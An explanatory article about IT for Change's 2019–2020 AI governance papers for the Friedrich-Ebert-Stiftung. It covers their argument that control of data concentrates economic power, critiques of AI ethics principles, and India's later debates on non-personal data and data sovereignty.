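# IT for Change's AI Governance Papers for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, 2019–2020

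## The papers, their authors and the debate in 2019

Between October 2019 and February 2020, the India office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation close to the Social Democratic Party, published five papers on artificial intelligence by IT for Change, a research and advocacy group in Bengaluru. The papers are part of a longer FES series, "Artificial Intelligence in India". In the lead paper, Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami discuss who gains from AI in general. They argue that the AI rules under discussion in 2019 dealt with unfair treatment by algorithms but did not address the economic power that comes from holding data. The other four papers are studies of farming, ports, schooling and finance in India.

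### Two organisations and a series

FES became interested in the subject because of its concern about jobs, as Patrick Ruether, its resident representative in New Delhi, explained in *India's Digitalisation* (2019), the page that launched the series. Millions of Indians enter the labour market every month, he wrote, and most of them work for small and very small firms, where nearly all work is informal and without social security. Bengaluru had become the call centre of the world, and automation now put that position under pressure. Ruether also mentioned rising criticism in India of data misuse, dependence on technology companies and unfair trade agreements. The foundation therefore wanted studies of particular industries, with scenarios and proposals for safeguards while there was still time to build them in.

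Gurumurthy, a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, co-wrote three of the five papers. She hoped the lead paper would change what people argued about in debates on AI. A shorter version, *Radicalising the AI governance agenda*, appeared in 2019 in GISWatch, an annual civil-society report on the information society. The shorter version describes the ownership and control of data as the "critical missing link".

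Gurumurthy and Chami published *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance* in October 2019. Gurumurthy and Deepti Bharthur published a paper on AI in Indian agriculture in November and *Impact of digitalisation in the ports sector* in December. Gurumurthy Kasinathan's paper on education appeared in January 2020, and Jai Vipra's paper on regulating AI in finance followed in February.

These dates are a little misleading because IT for Change had already issued its own editions of three of the papers. Gurumurthy and Bharthur's *Taking Stock of AI in Indian Agriculture* (2019) is dated August 2019 and includes a note that FES commissioned it. Kasinathan's *Making AI Work for Indian Education* (2019) has August on the cover but July on the title page, which also has a different title, about the right to education. Vipra's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Finance Sector in India* (2019) dates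 from October, four months before the FES edition. The education and agriculture studies therefore describe India as of mid-2019, well before the pandemic pushed schools and shops online. The lead paper did not reach SSRN, an online archive of research papers, until July 2021, so it is sometimes dated 2021.

Two other Indian organisations wrote the rest of the series. Tandem Research, a research collective working on technology, society and sustainability, wrote five volumes, including the first and later ones on cities and democracy. The Dialogue, a policy think tank, wrote about the car industry and information technology services. The list on Ruether's page runs to May 2020, and the finance paper is the last IT for Change title on it.

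### The terms the papers rely on

AI in 2019 mostly meant systems that perform one task. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *AI for All* (2019), by Urvashi Aneja, Vikrom Mathur and Abishek Reddy K. of Tandem Research, gives filtering spam and detecting cancerous growths as typical examples, and places general AI in the distant future. The IT for Change authors use "digital intelligence" to mean what computer systems learn from data and then use to make predictions and decisions.

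In farming, for example, a company collects satellite images and readings from soil sensors, and trains a model to recognise the conditions that tend to precede a poor harvest. The model then produces a warning for a farmer who faces the same conditions. Gurumurthy and Bharthur name real products of this sort, such as aWhere, which turns satellite data into information on weather, soil and crop health. The company gives the farmer advice but keeps the pooled readings and the model, and can sell what it has learned to the next farmer, an insurer or a seed firm. Gurumurthy and Chami use the term "intelligence capital" for digital intelligence held in this way as a productive asset.

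Most of the raw material in the example is non-personal data, meaning data that nobody can trace to an individual, such as soil, weather or traffic readings. The label is not always reliable, because the yield of a single plot on a smallholding may well identify the family that works it. Privacy law protects people, so a company can gather a great deal of soil data without the law applying. A debate that treats data mainly as a privacy matter will tend to overlook non-personal data altogether.

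A platform is a company whose digital system organises dealings between other parties and records data about them. Flipkart, the Indian online shop that Walmart controls, connects sellers and buyers and records what both do. Mandvi Kulshreshtha, the FES programme adviser who worked on the series, wrote about Walmart-Flipkart and the seed and chemicals group Bayer-Monsanto in the German magazine *Südasien* (2020). She argued that their control of combined data sets gives them an unfair advantage and in the long run endangers the livelihood of most farms.

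The last basic term, "global value chain", is older than AI. It means the set of steps that make and sell a product, spread over countries that earn very unequal shares. A shirt may be made from cotton grown in one country, sewn in another and sold by a brand in a third, and the brand usually keeps the largest part of the price. Gurumurthy and Chami want poorer countries to use AI to move up such chains. In GISWatch they cite UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, which reported in 2018 that the gap between a few big winners and everyone else in these chains had widened while platforms were reorganising them. This shows only that the two things happened together, but the lead paper's case depends on one having caused the other.

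### "AI for All" and the wave of principles

In June 2018 the Indian government's think tank, NITI Aayog, set the terms of the local debate with a discussion paper on a national AI strategy, published under the slogan "#AIforAll". The paper named health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport as the fields where AI should serve development. NITI Aayog proposed a national marketplace for data and AI, and wanted India to become a "garage" where companies would try out AI products for the developing world. Sharma (2025), in *India's Developmental Approach in AI and Competences*, traces the slogan to the Hindi motto "Sabka Saath Sabka Vikas", which he translates as everyone's cooperation leading to balanced growth. Germany's AI strategy, published in 2018, also referred to AI for all.

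FES and two of its partners all criticised the Indian strategy, including its data marketplace. Aneja, Mathur and Reddy thought that the planners overstated what AI could do and understated its risks, which made the marketplace and the garage worrying proposals. Kulshreshtha objected that the market for data left out the people and communities who produce it. Gurumurthy and Bharthur said the planners had not worked out any legal or institutional checks on who could use the data and for what. They also argued that there was less to trade than the strategy assumed, because government farm data was patchy and mostly aggregated, while farming problems are local.

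Abroad, governments, international bodies, companies and advocacy groups were publishing sets of AI principles in these years. By July 2019 a mapping project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had covered more than 32 of them. Privacy, fairness and freedom from discrimination came up in principles from all four kinds of organisation. The best-known sets included the OECD's recommendation on AI, the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and the Toronto Declaration, a civil-society text on equality and non-discrimination. Gurumurthy and Chami accept that biased systems need correcting but object that the principles go no further.

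They go further in the abstract of the lead paper, where they write that debates on AI governance hardly allude to AI's part in unequal economic power. This is fair as a description of the official principles but too strong for the debate as a whole. *AI for All*, the first volume of the same series, has a section on the concentration of power, in which Aneja and her co-authors describe "new data oligopolies" that work against markets and the public interest. Tandem had first published that text in December 2018. It came out of a workshop group that included Gurumurthy and the official who led NITI Aayog's work on emerging technologies.

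### A neutral tool, or a product of its economy

Ruether and Kulshreshtha's preface to the series appears in both *AI for All* and Gurumurthy and Chami's paper. They write that AI, like any other technology, is "neither good nor bad", and that the outcome depends on what people make of it through rules and regulations. They add that India's use of AI was at an early stage, so the country could still make it a success for everybody.

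In the preface, AI is a finished tool that society decides how to use. Gurumurthy and Chami instead hold that AI technologies "reinforce and are constituted by an economic logic based on profit maximisation". In their view, the pursuit of profit has already settled what companies build, which data they collect and whom they shut out, long before any regulator looks at how a bank or a school applies the result. A rule against biased loan decisions might make the decisions fairer, but the lender would still keep its data and the advantage it brings.

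The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. Gurumurthy and Chami do not treat AI as beyond repair. They want states to use it for development, and they too look to rules, though theirs would cover ownership and the movement of data across borders. The preface includes the question of who will benefit, "investors, big tech, users, or society as a whole". In early 2020 Kulshreshtha, an employee of the foundation that had called the technology neutral, wrote in *Südasien* that progressives would have to fight over the ownership, collection and management of data in the coming years. This is close to IT for Change's position. The two sides still differ, mostly over how far the rules have to go.

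The partners themselves differed more. In December 2020 Kulshreshtha interviewed all three for FES's *AI and associated tech developments hold threats but also opportunities* (2020). Tandem Research asked for firm limits on some uses, such as automated facial recognition, and for market policies to check big technology companies, whose influence the pandemic had increased. The Dialogue was the most hopeful. It said that technology would be key to India's recovery and that automation need not cause joblessness so long as workers kept learning new skills, but it also called for an independent data protection authority. Each partner answered a different question, so the interview is a poor guide to exactly where they disagreed.

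IT for Change's own answer was practical and focused on schools and farms. It saw little scope for AI in Indian education, because large parts of the country lacked devices, connections and reliable electricity, and because data on how teachers and pupils interact existed only for the very small share who learned online. In farming, big-data methods were poorly suited to small, scattered plots. The group did see promise in local ventures that put farmers' collectives first, which it described as "funded by global investment" while still protecting local economies from capture by big technology firms. This seems to conflict with GISWatch, where Gurumurthy and Chami had called for controls on foreign investment in digital start-ups. The two positions can be reconciled, since they aimed the controls at investors who would destroy domestic firms, but someone would have to identify those investors,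 and the interview gives no test for doing so.

### What makes a problem "wicked"

The phrase in the lead paper's title comes from the theory of planning. Horst Rittel, who taught design at Berkeley, and Melvin Webber, who taught city planning there, made it famous in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that science has developed to deal with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, where people agree on what the problem is and can tell when they have solved it. Social policy problems are never tame, because a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. Rittel and Webber called these problems "wicked", by which they did not mean evil, and concluded that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" to them without severe qualifications.

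They gave ten properties of wicked problems, which Doker (2025) goes through one by one in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*. Most of them apply to a decision India faced at the time, whether to make companies store Indian data inside the country. There is no agreed statement of the problem, since officials spoke of police access to data while others saw a question of industrial strategy. Nobody can list all the options, and the matter is never finished. A policy can be better or worse but not correct, and its effects come slowly and are mixed with other changes in the economy. Once firms have built data centres to comply, the government cannot start over, and other countries' experience applies only in part. The problem is also a symptom of another one, foreign ownership of the main platforms. The officials who decide will have to answer for the consequences. Aneja and her co-authors noted in *AI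 for All* that local storage rules might simply create oligopolies at home.

How people explain a problem determines the remedy they propose. In the debate over AI governance, those who attribute the harm to biased data ask for audits, while those who attribute it to ownership ask for data to be distributed differently.

Tandem, drawing on a 2008 article by the policy scholar B. W. Head, defines a "wicked problem" by its complexity, uncertainty and conflicting values, and draws the usual lesson that governments should proceed by trial, consultation and revision. Gurumurthy and Chami rely on the term much less. It is absent from their abstract, and in GISWatch it appears only in a footnote that gives the longer paper's title. None of the notes there refers to Rittel and Webber. In the closing sentence of the lead paper, the wicked problem is development, with AI as one part of it. There is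 also some tension between the title and the argument, because Rittel and Webber doubted that anyone could give a definitive account of a social problem, and Gurumurthy and Chami come rather close to giving one when they trace the trouble to who controls the data.

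## Why the lead paper finds ethics and rights frameworks insufficient

Gurumurthy and Chami sort the AI governance debates of 2019 into four groups: human rights, the future of work, democracy and the public sphere, and the use of AI in weapons. They accept that each group deals with real harms, but they make much the same criticism of all four, that the remedies do not address economic power.

### Four debates and their silences

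By 2019 researchers had documented many rights violations, mostly in rich countries. The scores courts used to predict reoffending and the facial recognition police used did the most harm to racial minorities and immigrants. Welfare offices ran intrusive automated checks on poor people. Hiring software that was supposed to improve on managers' judgment reproduced their prejudices, and lenders and insurers used profiling to exclude some groups. Gurumurthy and Chami add that activists protested against a plan for Palantir, a data analytics company with links to the CIA, to build a system for the UN World Food Programme's aid deliveries. Only 40 per cent of countries in Asia and Africa had a privacy or data protection law at the time, so the debate in those regions had barely begun.

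The proposed remedies were mostly transparency, audits and technical standards. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was writing a standard against algorithmic bias, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2019 would have let the Federal Trade Commission inspect companies' algorithms. Gurumurthy and Chami call such measures necessary but say the debate neglects "collective autonomy and choice". They mean that AI can change the livelihoods open to a whole community, regardless of whom the algorithm favours within it.

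The debate on work is largely about numbers of jobs. The lead paper gives a forecast that over 40 per cent of workers would lose their jobs within 15 to 25 years, or by some time between 2034 and 2044. It is too early to call this wrong, but in 2026 economists were still arguing about whether AI had reduced the hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations, which would be a far smaller effect. The paper opens with a forecast that AI will add 13 to 15 trillion dollars of economic activity by 2030, which deserves the same caution.

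The argument does not depend on either figure. Gurumurthy and Chami object to the remedies. They describe the worst of them as "individualistic fixes" that leave each person to cope with the digital economy alone. Retraining, which The Dialogue recommended, is one example. A taxi driver who learns to work through an app may well keep earning, but the platform sets the fares and keeps the data.

Disinformation and targeted political advertising dominated the debate on democracy a year after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles. Platforms responded with fact-checkers and rules on content. Gurumurthy and Chami's general criticism is that such debates don't address the political economy of AI. That criticism would apply here because a platform that removes false posts still makes its money by recording what users do and selling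 their attention.

In talks on weapons, diplomats at the UN in Geneva have argued for years about whether a human must make every decision to kill. The same charge would be that a treaty on this point leaves a few countries and their companies with their existing technical lead. This is true but seems a weak objection, because such a treaty is meant to save lives, not to share out data.

### From unfair treatment to lost choices

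The argument behind the survey starts with bias. A biased system treats some people as having lesser standing, which Gurumurthy and Chami call misrecognition, and better data and audits can correct this. But AI also concentrates intelligence capital, a productive resource, in a few transnational companies. Because a system's owner decides what is on offer, the system could treat everybody alike and still leave them all with fewer choices. If so, fairness rules alone cannot bring about "equality of autonomy", which the paper explains as the spread across society of the ability and means to choose one's course of life.

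Gurumurthy and Chami's best example comes from farming, where seed and chemical companies such as Bayer and ChemChina were moving into farm data. They write that data on soil, climate and inputs allows large companies to "game" the markets in which small farmers buy. This might happen if a company with sensors across a district learned of a likely pest outbreak before the farmers did. It could then raise the price of the pesticide, or sell it only together with its own seed, in the villages where no other dealer operates.

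Soil moisture is not personal data, so privacy law does not apply. Every farmer in the village pays the same price, whatever their caste or sex, so there is no discrimination to correct and the model would pass a bias audit. But the farmer still has to accept the company's terms or lose the crop.

The example separates two kinds of harm, but it doesn't fully support the argument. Dealers charged as much as buyers would pay long before they had sensors, and the harm depends on the village having only one dealer. With three dealers, the same forecast might bring more pesticide to the right place in time. Gurumurthy and Chami answer that the data itself keeps rivals out, but that is a further claim about data enclosure and needs its own evidence.

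The lead paper attributes the term "equality of autonomy" to the economist Amartya Sen, but the phrase is probably not his. The paper's definition is very close to one that Sunder Katwala, then head of the Fabian Society, a British think tank, gave in the *Guardian* in 2010, except that Katwala wanted the means of choice spread "as equally as possible". Sen's own word is "capability", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains in terms of the valuable "beings and doings", such as good health, to which a person has real access. In *Development as Freedom* (2000), Sen judges a society by the substantive freedoms its members enjoy.

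Sen's work suits the lead paper in some ways. Sen distinguishes the processes that let people decide freely from the opportunities they actually have, and warns against considering only one. Nobody forces the farmer in the example to buy anything, so the process looks free, but the farmer has fewer opportunities than before.

But Sen also denies that resources are a reliable measure of freedom. He points out that men in China and in the Indian state of Kerala were more likely to reach old age than African American men, who were many times richer. By this test, a company's ownership of the data and the model would not be enough to show how free farmers are. If the company's advice doubles a farmer's harvest, the farmer may have more freedom without owning any more data. Someone would have to study farmers' lives to find out.

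The distinction between misrecognition and maldistribution comes from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. In *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, Fraser (1996) distinguished between claims for redistribution, from rich to poor or from North to South, and claims for recognition, in which a group wants equal respect without having to adopt the majority's norms. She thought that recognition was drawing attention away from redistribution, and Gurumurthy and Chami see the same thing happening in AI governance. Fraser concluded that justice requires both.

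Recognition and redistribution are hard to separate in practice. *Equality, Identity and Social Justice*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, describes how biased norms become part of the state and the economy and so skew the distribution of resources, while poverty keeps people from taking an equal part in public life. Several of the lead paper's cases of bias concern welfare, jobs, housing and credit. When a biased model refuses a woman a loan, she loses money as well as respect, and a rule that gets her the loan redistributes something. Bias remedies are therefore not wholly a matter of recognition, though they do not change who owns the lending system and collects the returns from it.

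### Principles without enforcement

Gurumurthy and Chami also make the simpler complaint that companies do not follow the ethics principles they publish. Publishing principles to look responsible or avoid regulation, without changing conduct, is usually called ethics washing. This problem is separate from distribution, because a company could follow its code fully and still own all the data.

The lead paper's main case is Google, which had worked for the US military on Project Maven, a system for analysing drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. On 7 June, Google announced AI principles that ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm,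 and any whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It also let the Maven contract lapse. The closest the principles came to addressing distribution was a promise to keep considering when to make technology available non-commercially.

According to Gurumurthy and Chami, Google then "went on to initiate" Project Dragonfly, a search app for China that would hide results on subjects the government had banned. They have the order wrong, since The Intercept (2018), which revealed the project, reported that it had been under way since spring 2017. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes a group meeting about it as early as February 2017, about sixteen months before the principles.

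This weakens the example, since Google conceived the project before it adopted the code. But the corrected story is not much better for the company. In July 2018, a month after Google promised to respect human rights, its head of search told staff to be ready to launch the app at short notice. In July 2019, three months before the lead paper came out, Google told a US Senate committee that it had ended the project.

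The other case is Microsoft, which said it had given up some business on the advice of its ethics board. It never disclosed which uses the board had vetoed, so Gurumurthy and Chami call the claim unverifiable. They are right, but this is a reason to demand disclosure, not evidence that Microsoft did anything wrong.

Later events support the complaint better than Dragonfly does. On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, explained that the technology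 had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. The old principles had included a notice that the list of excluded uses might change.

In May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified military networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that October over its military contracts. Google (2026) still says that its AI principles, now revised, guide its work. Employees won the original pledge by protesting, but nobody outside the company had the power to hold Google to it.

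Some philosophers and lawyers thought the attack on ethics washing went too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued that critics had begun to treat ethics as nothing more than company boards and codes, and so to dismiss moral philosophy along with them. Her point is relevant to the lead paper, whose standard of justice is itself moral philosophy. Gurumurthy and Chami need ethics themselves, and their objection makes most sense as an objection to letting companies write and police their own ethical rules.

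### What rights and binding law can reach

The case against rights frameworks depends on which rights are considered. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which India joined in 1979, covers work, food and an adequate standard of living, and forbids depriving a people of its own means of subsistence. In December 2018 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on the rights of peasants, including a right to seeds. The farmer facing a single dealer could appeal to both texts, but the declaration is not binding and the covenant puts its duties on states, so neither would give the farmer an easy claim against a company.

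Gurumurthy and Chami's criticism is therefore stronger against the AI principles of 2019, which borrowed mainly privacy and non-discrimination from human rights law, than against human rights law as a whole. They themselves appeal to rights when they warn that smart-city projects run with large technology companies can override residents' collective right to participation and self-determination.

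Gurumurthy and a colleague made this position more explicit in *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* (2023), IT for Change's submission to the UN technology envoy's office. They call for a "supra-liberal" framework that would add collective rights and take account of historical injustice. This would extend human rights considerably but not replace them.

Voluntary codes have persisted, and Gasser (2024), in *Governing AI With Intelligence*, counts hundreds of sets of AI ethics principles from public and private bodies. But some governments have since passed binding laws, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best test of whether enforcement was all that was missing. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and gives the makers and users of "high-risk" systems duties that include data quality, documentation and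 human oversight. Companies that break the rules face heavy fines. This answers much of the complaint about ethics washing.

The Act does much less about distribution. Its high-risk list includes systems that decide on jobs, credit, school places and public benefits, so the Act affects who gets some important resources, and it requires these decisions to be sound. It does not specify who should own the data or the model. A program that sets pesticide prices from soil readings is not on the list, so the company in the farming example could comply with the Act and carry on as before. The EU has dealt with access to data in other laws. The Data Act, for example, gives users of connected machines, including tractors, a right to the data those machines produce.

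In its submission, IT for Change complains that "responsible AI" is reduced in practice to product safety, and that regulators address discrimination or disinformation one at a time without examining the profit motives behind them. It also warns that applying strict rules designed for the most capable models to every developer can ruin small developers and entrench the largest companies, so a safety law could make the distribution of economic power worse.

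## How control of data becomes economic power, and the proposed remedies

Gurumurthy and Chami argue that a company that controls data can keep rivals out of its market and keep poorer countries in badly paid work. Their criticism of ethics codes and most of their remedies depend on this claim.

### From recorded sales to intelligence capital

A platform such as Amazon or Flipkart shows how this is supposed to happen. It records every search, price, purchase and return. A pressure cooker seller there sees only their own orders, while the company sees what all the buyers looked for, including what they failed to find. The company keeps these records to itself, which is called data enclosure, and trains models on them to forecast demand, rank products and set prices. The data and models together are its intelligence capital. Better forecasts make deliveries cheaper and faster, which attracts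 more buyers and sellers, whose transactions produce more data.

After some years, a new shop can't match an established online marketplace's service because it lacks the marketplace's records, and sellers can't leave because the buyers are all there. Gurumurthy and Chami see the same pattern between countries. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, own the AI models, while poorer countries supply data and cheap labour and then pay for the services. In a global value chain, the companies that hold the data do the forecasting and design, and the lowest bidder manufactures the product, such as a pressure cooker.

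Some evidence from India suggests that platforms use data in this way. Reuters, citing internal Amazon documents, reported in October 2021 that employees in India had studied the site's sales data to choose products to copy for the company's own brands, and had pushed those brands up the search results. Amazon denied the allegations.

The evidence that the advantage keeps growing is weaker. In a 2019 study of Amazon's sales forecasts, Patrick Bajari and other economists found that forecasts for a product improved as its sales history lengthened, but by less and less, and that adding more products in the same category brought no clear gain. If returns level off like this, a rival with a few years of records might come fairly close to matching an established firm's forecasts.

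Trade agreements can protect the arrangement in law. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement, in force since December 2018, stops governments from blocking companies' transfers of data abroad, with exceptions for public policy. Another clause stops them from demanding source code as a condition of selling software. "Free flow" in such agreements lets a company move its data across borders but gives no one else the right to use it. These clauses would make it harder for a government that has signed them to require a foreign platform to keep data where a local pool could draw on it, or to inspect an algorithm before it goes on sale. Talks on e-commerce rules among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) began in January 2019. India stayed out, and in June it refused to sign the G20's Osaka declaration on data flows.

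### Where the 11 per cent comes from

Gurumurthy and Chami cite a projection that the global South will get only 11 per cent of the $15 trillion gain from AI by 2030. They took it from *Excitement, concern, and hope for AI in the Global South*, a post by Matthew Smith of the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian funder. Smith gives the percentage without a breakdown.

The number apparently comes from the consultancy PwC's 2017 report *Sizing the prize*, which put the worldwide gain at 15.7 trillion dollars. China would get 7 trillion, Latin America 0.5 trillion, and Africa, Oceania and the smaller Asian markets together 1.2 trillion. The global South's share is therefore 10.8 per cent without China and about 55 per cent with it.

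PwC's model does show the gap. Its percentages imply that the two poorer groups would have had a little over a quarter of world output without AI, so 11 per cent is less than half of a proportional share. But PwC attributes the gap to slower adoption of AI and does not mention who controls the data. A government that accepted this explanation would try to speed up adoption, including of foreign products, which is nearly the opposite of what Gurumurthy and Chami advise. Smith does mention data, but his complaint is about a shortage of local data rather than its capture, since training data tends to come from the North and often doesn't suit the South.

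PwC's report contains better support for the lead paper in a passage about companies. Its analysts expected front-runners' customer data to make it harder for slower competitors to keep pace, and thought it could eventually make the front-runners' advantage "unassailable".

### The remedies

The most unusual proposal is a "rule of origin" for data. In trade law, such a rule decides which country a product comes from and so what duty it pays. Gurumurthy and Chami want to apply the idea to data, giving the place where data arises a claim over its use. Trade officials could then administer data sovereignty, the claimed right of a state or community to set terms for data from its territory or members. The rule would be hard to apply. When a German tourist in Bengaluru books a taxi through an American app, at least three countries have some claim to the data, and a model trained on a billion such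 trips has no single origin.

The papers also propose a binding global framework on data and AI, since a country acting alone could lose investment or face a trade complaint. Within each country, the state would build public data pools and compel dominant firms to contribute. It would also develop local public AI systems, so that the largest companies are not the pools' only users. Limits on foreign investment would prevent investors from buying up domestic start-ups before they could grow. Regulators would also audit algorithms, the only one of these measures already proposed in the ethics debate.

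These measures depend on one another. Without wider capacity to train models on it, a public data pool mainly helps the companies with the most engineers. An investment limit protects start-ups, but they still need the pool for data to train on.

### Is data the scarce resource?

A company can shut others out of the data it holds, and they can't go back and measure last year's rain or reconstruct the sales on someone else's platform. "Enclosure", a word from the fencing of common land, describes this exclusion, though the comparison with land seems imperfect because data is non-rivalrous, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up. A company that measures rainfall in a district doesn't stop a farmers' cooperative from putting up its own gauges, and it would still have its own copy of the data if it shared.

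This is a good reply, but it supports only half of the programme. If firms in Nairobi or California can use an Indian data pool without diminishing it, there is little reason to reserve it for Indians, except to give local firms a head start.

The history of chatbots fits the lead paper's argument less well. OpenAI had no search engine, shop or social network when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had trained its models largely on text from the open web, and for a time it overtook Google, which had two decades of people's searches. OpenAI did, however, need Microsoft's money and data centres.

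Access to chips has since become a matter between governments. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. Control over Indian data would not have exempted India from the caps. The United States withdrew the rule in May, before they took effect. Electricity use shows how unevenly the world's computing is spread. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the United States, China and Europe accounted for about 85 per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2024. Skills are a further limit, because many of the AI researchers India trains go to work abroad.

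India's budget suggests that its officials feel the shortage of computing capacity more than the shortage of data. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, in March 2024, it set aside about 45.6 billion rupees for computing capacity and about 2 billion for a datasets platform. By the end of 2025 the mission was offering some 38,000 graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run, at subsidised rates.

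Data still matters. A model that predicts pests in one district or delays at one port needs far less computing than a chatbot, and the local records it relies on are not available on the web. The lead paper's account fits such narrow systems much better than it fits the general models that came later.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give poorer countries a way to gain AI capability without any claim over data. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* found that low-income countries and most middle-income ones play a marginal role in AI innovation. It suggested that most developing countries may not need to build large, general-purpose foundation models, since they can adapt existing open-source ones. Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, did this in May 2025 when it trained an open model from the French firm Mistral further on Indian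 languages. Over 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries in April 2025, so people there were already using AI, though their conversations went to a company abroad.

In 2023, IT for Change argued that large companies controlled most of the funding, computing power and training data behind open models, so start-ups building on those models enriched the large companies. This was a fair description of the American market at the time. Many of the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and a country that relies on them depends on those companies continuing to release new ones. Unlike a subscriber to a closed service, however, the country keeps the models it has already downloaded.

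### India's committee on non-personal data

India came closest to trying the lead paper's remedies through a committee that included Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed the committee's eight members in September 2019, a month before the paper appeared, to propose rules for non-personal data. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chaired the committee, and the president of NASSCOM, the software industry's association, was also a member.

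MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, revised in December 2020, lists sovereignty as its first guiding principle: "India has rights over data of India, its people and organisations." The committee proposed giving communities a right to benefit from data about them and to prevent harm from it. A public body or non-profit organisation would act as a community's "data trustee" and assemble a "high-value dataset" for the public good. A farmers' organisation, for example, could become the trustee for soil and rainfall data in its district and request the relevant fields from companies that collect them. If a company refused, a new Non-Personal Data Authority would decide. Any organisation registered in India could then ask to use the dataset.

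The law would have created a public data pool with compulsory contributions, much as the lead paper wanted, but with large exceptions. Private companies would have had to hand over selected fields of raw data and aggregate figures, but not complete raw datasets, trade secrets or "inferred" data, meaning the conclusions they draw with their own methods. They would therefore have shared some of the raw material but kept their intelligence capital.

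Singh seems to have accepted this. Bawa (2021), in *Rationale for Non-Personal Data (NPD) Governance*, summarised a session in which Singh explained the plan to start-ups. He thought voluntary sharing doesn't work, and that some data is infrastructure every firm in a trade needs. Companies would build "intelligence services" on it and compete on those. "Don't make data hoarding your competitive advantage," he told them. On this view, private intelligence capital is acceptable as long as everyone starts from the same data, which is a milder position than the lead paper's.

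The committee received over 1,500 comments on its first draft, of July 2020, and most stakeholders opposed compulsory sharing, according to Mondaq's *Summary of the Revised Report of the Committee of Experts*. The revised version limited compulsory sharing to high-value datasets. The committee also expected a problem with its own design, because large firms registered in India but controlled from abroad might become "disproportionate users" of the datasets. IT for Change later proposed requiring private developers who build on public data to contribute something back to the pool, and setting a time limit on access to government data.

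The other serious objection to data sovereignty is that it could strengthen state surveillance. A government that can compel companies to hand over data can use it to watch people, and combining even anonymous records often identifies individuals. Gurumurthy and Chami answer that communities should hold data locally and that a separation of powers should check the state. The committee provided for trustees outside government, but it also suggested the health ministry as a possible trustee for diabetes data. For "sovereign purposes" such as security, law enforcement and pandemics, officials would decide case by case how detailed the data should be, and the new authority would not judge whether a request was valid. The proposal therefore lacked the safeguard Gurumurthy and Chami rely on where the state's power was greatest. MeitY correctly pointed out that existing laws already allowed such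 requests, but that is not very reassuring.

In *Comments on the Report by the Committee of Experts*, Bailey, Parsheera and Sane (2021) pointed out that the first draft would give the state access to non-personal data for public purposes.

### What India adopted instead

India's Parliament never passed a law on non-personal data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023 covers only digital personal data. It allows transfers abroad except to countries the government names, and lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. The rules made under the Act in November 2025 restored a little data sovereignty by letting the government specify kinds of personal data that the most significant companies must keep in India.

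The constitutional basis for compulsory data sharing has also narrowed. The committee had relied on Article 39, which directs the state to distribute the community's "material resources" for the common good, and on an old judicial opinion that the phrase covered everything of value. In November 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that opinion and held that not all private property is a resource of the community. Concentration in private hands is one of the factors the court listed for deciding what qualifies, so a data-sharing law might still survive, but the government would have to argue that each kind of data qualifies.

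In March 2025 the government opened AIKosh, a public platform for datasets and models. It is a data pool of a sort, but companies don't have to contribute. MeitY's AI governance guidelines, published that November, recommend relying mostly on existing laws instead of a new AI act, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". India has adopted the proposals for data pools and public computing but dropped the requirement that companies contribute data.

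In trade talks, India has kept to its position on data more closely than its position on source code. The United States withdrew its support for the clauses on data and source code at the WTO in October 2023 because it wanted room to regulate large technology companies at home, and the e-commerce text that negotiators settled in July 2024 contains neither. India still opposes bringing that text into WTO law. Yet in its trade agreement with the United Kingdom, signed in July 2025, India agreed not to demand source code as a condition of sale, with exceptions for regulators' investigations. Such a clause still allows an audit after a complaint but makes routine inspection before sale difficult. India made no binding commitment on data flows, though it agreed to consult the United Kingdom if it makes one to another country. In February 2026 it also promised the United States that it would work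 towards digital trade rules.

### IT for Change after 2020

In a February 2020 keynote to an academic conference on AI and ethics, Gurumurthy still put data ownership and data sovereignty at the centre of AI governance. By 2023 IT for Change wanted to break up "data and compute power" together. It proposed an AI commons with collective rights, development aid for AI research in poorer countries, and a global research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

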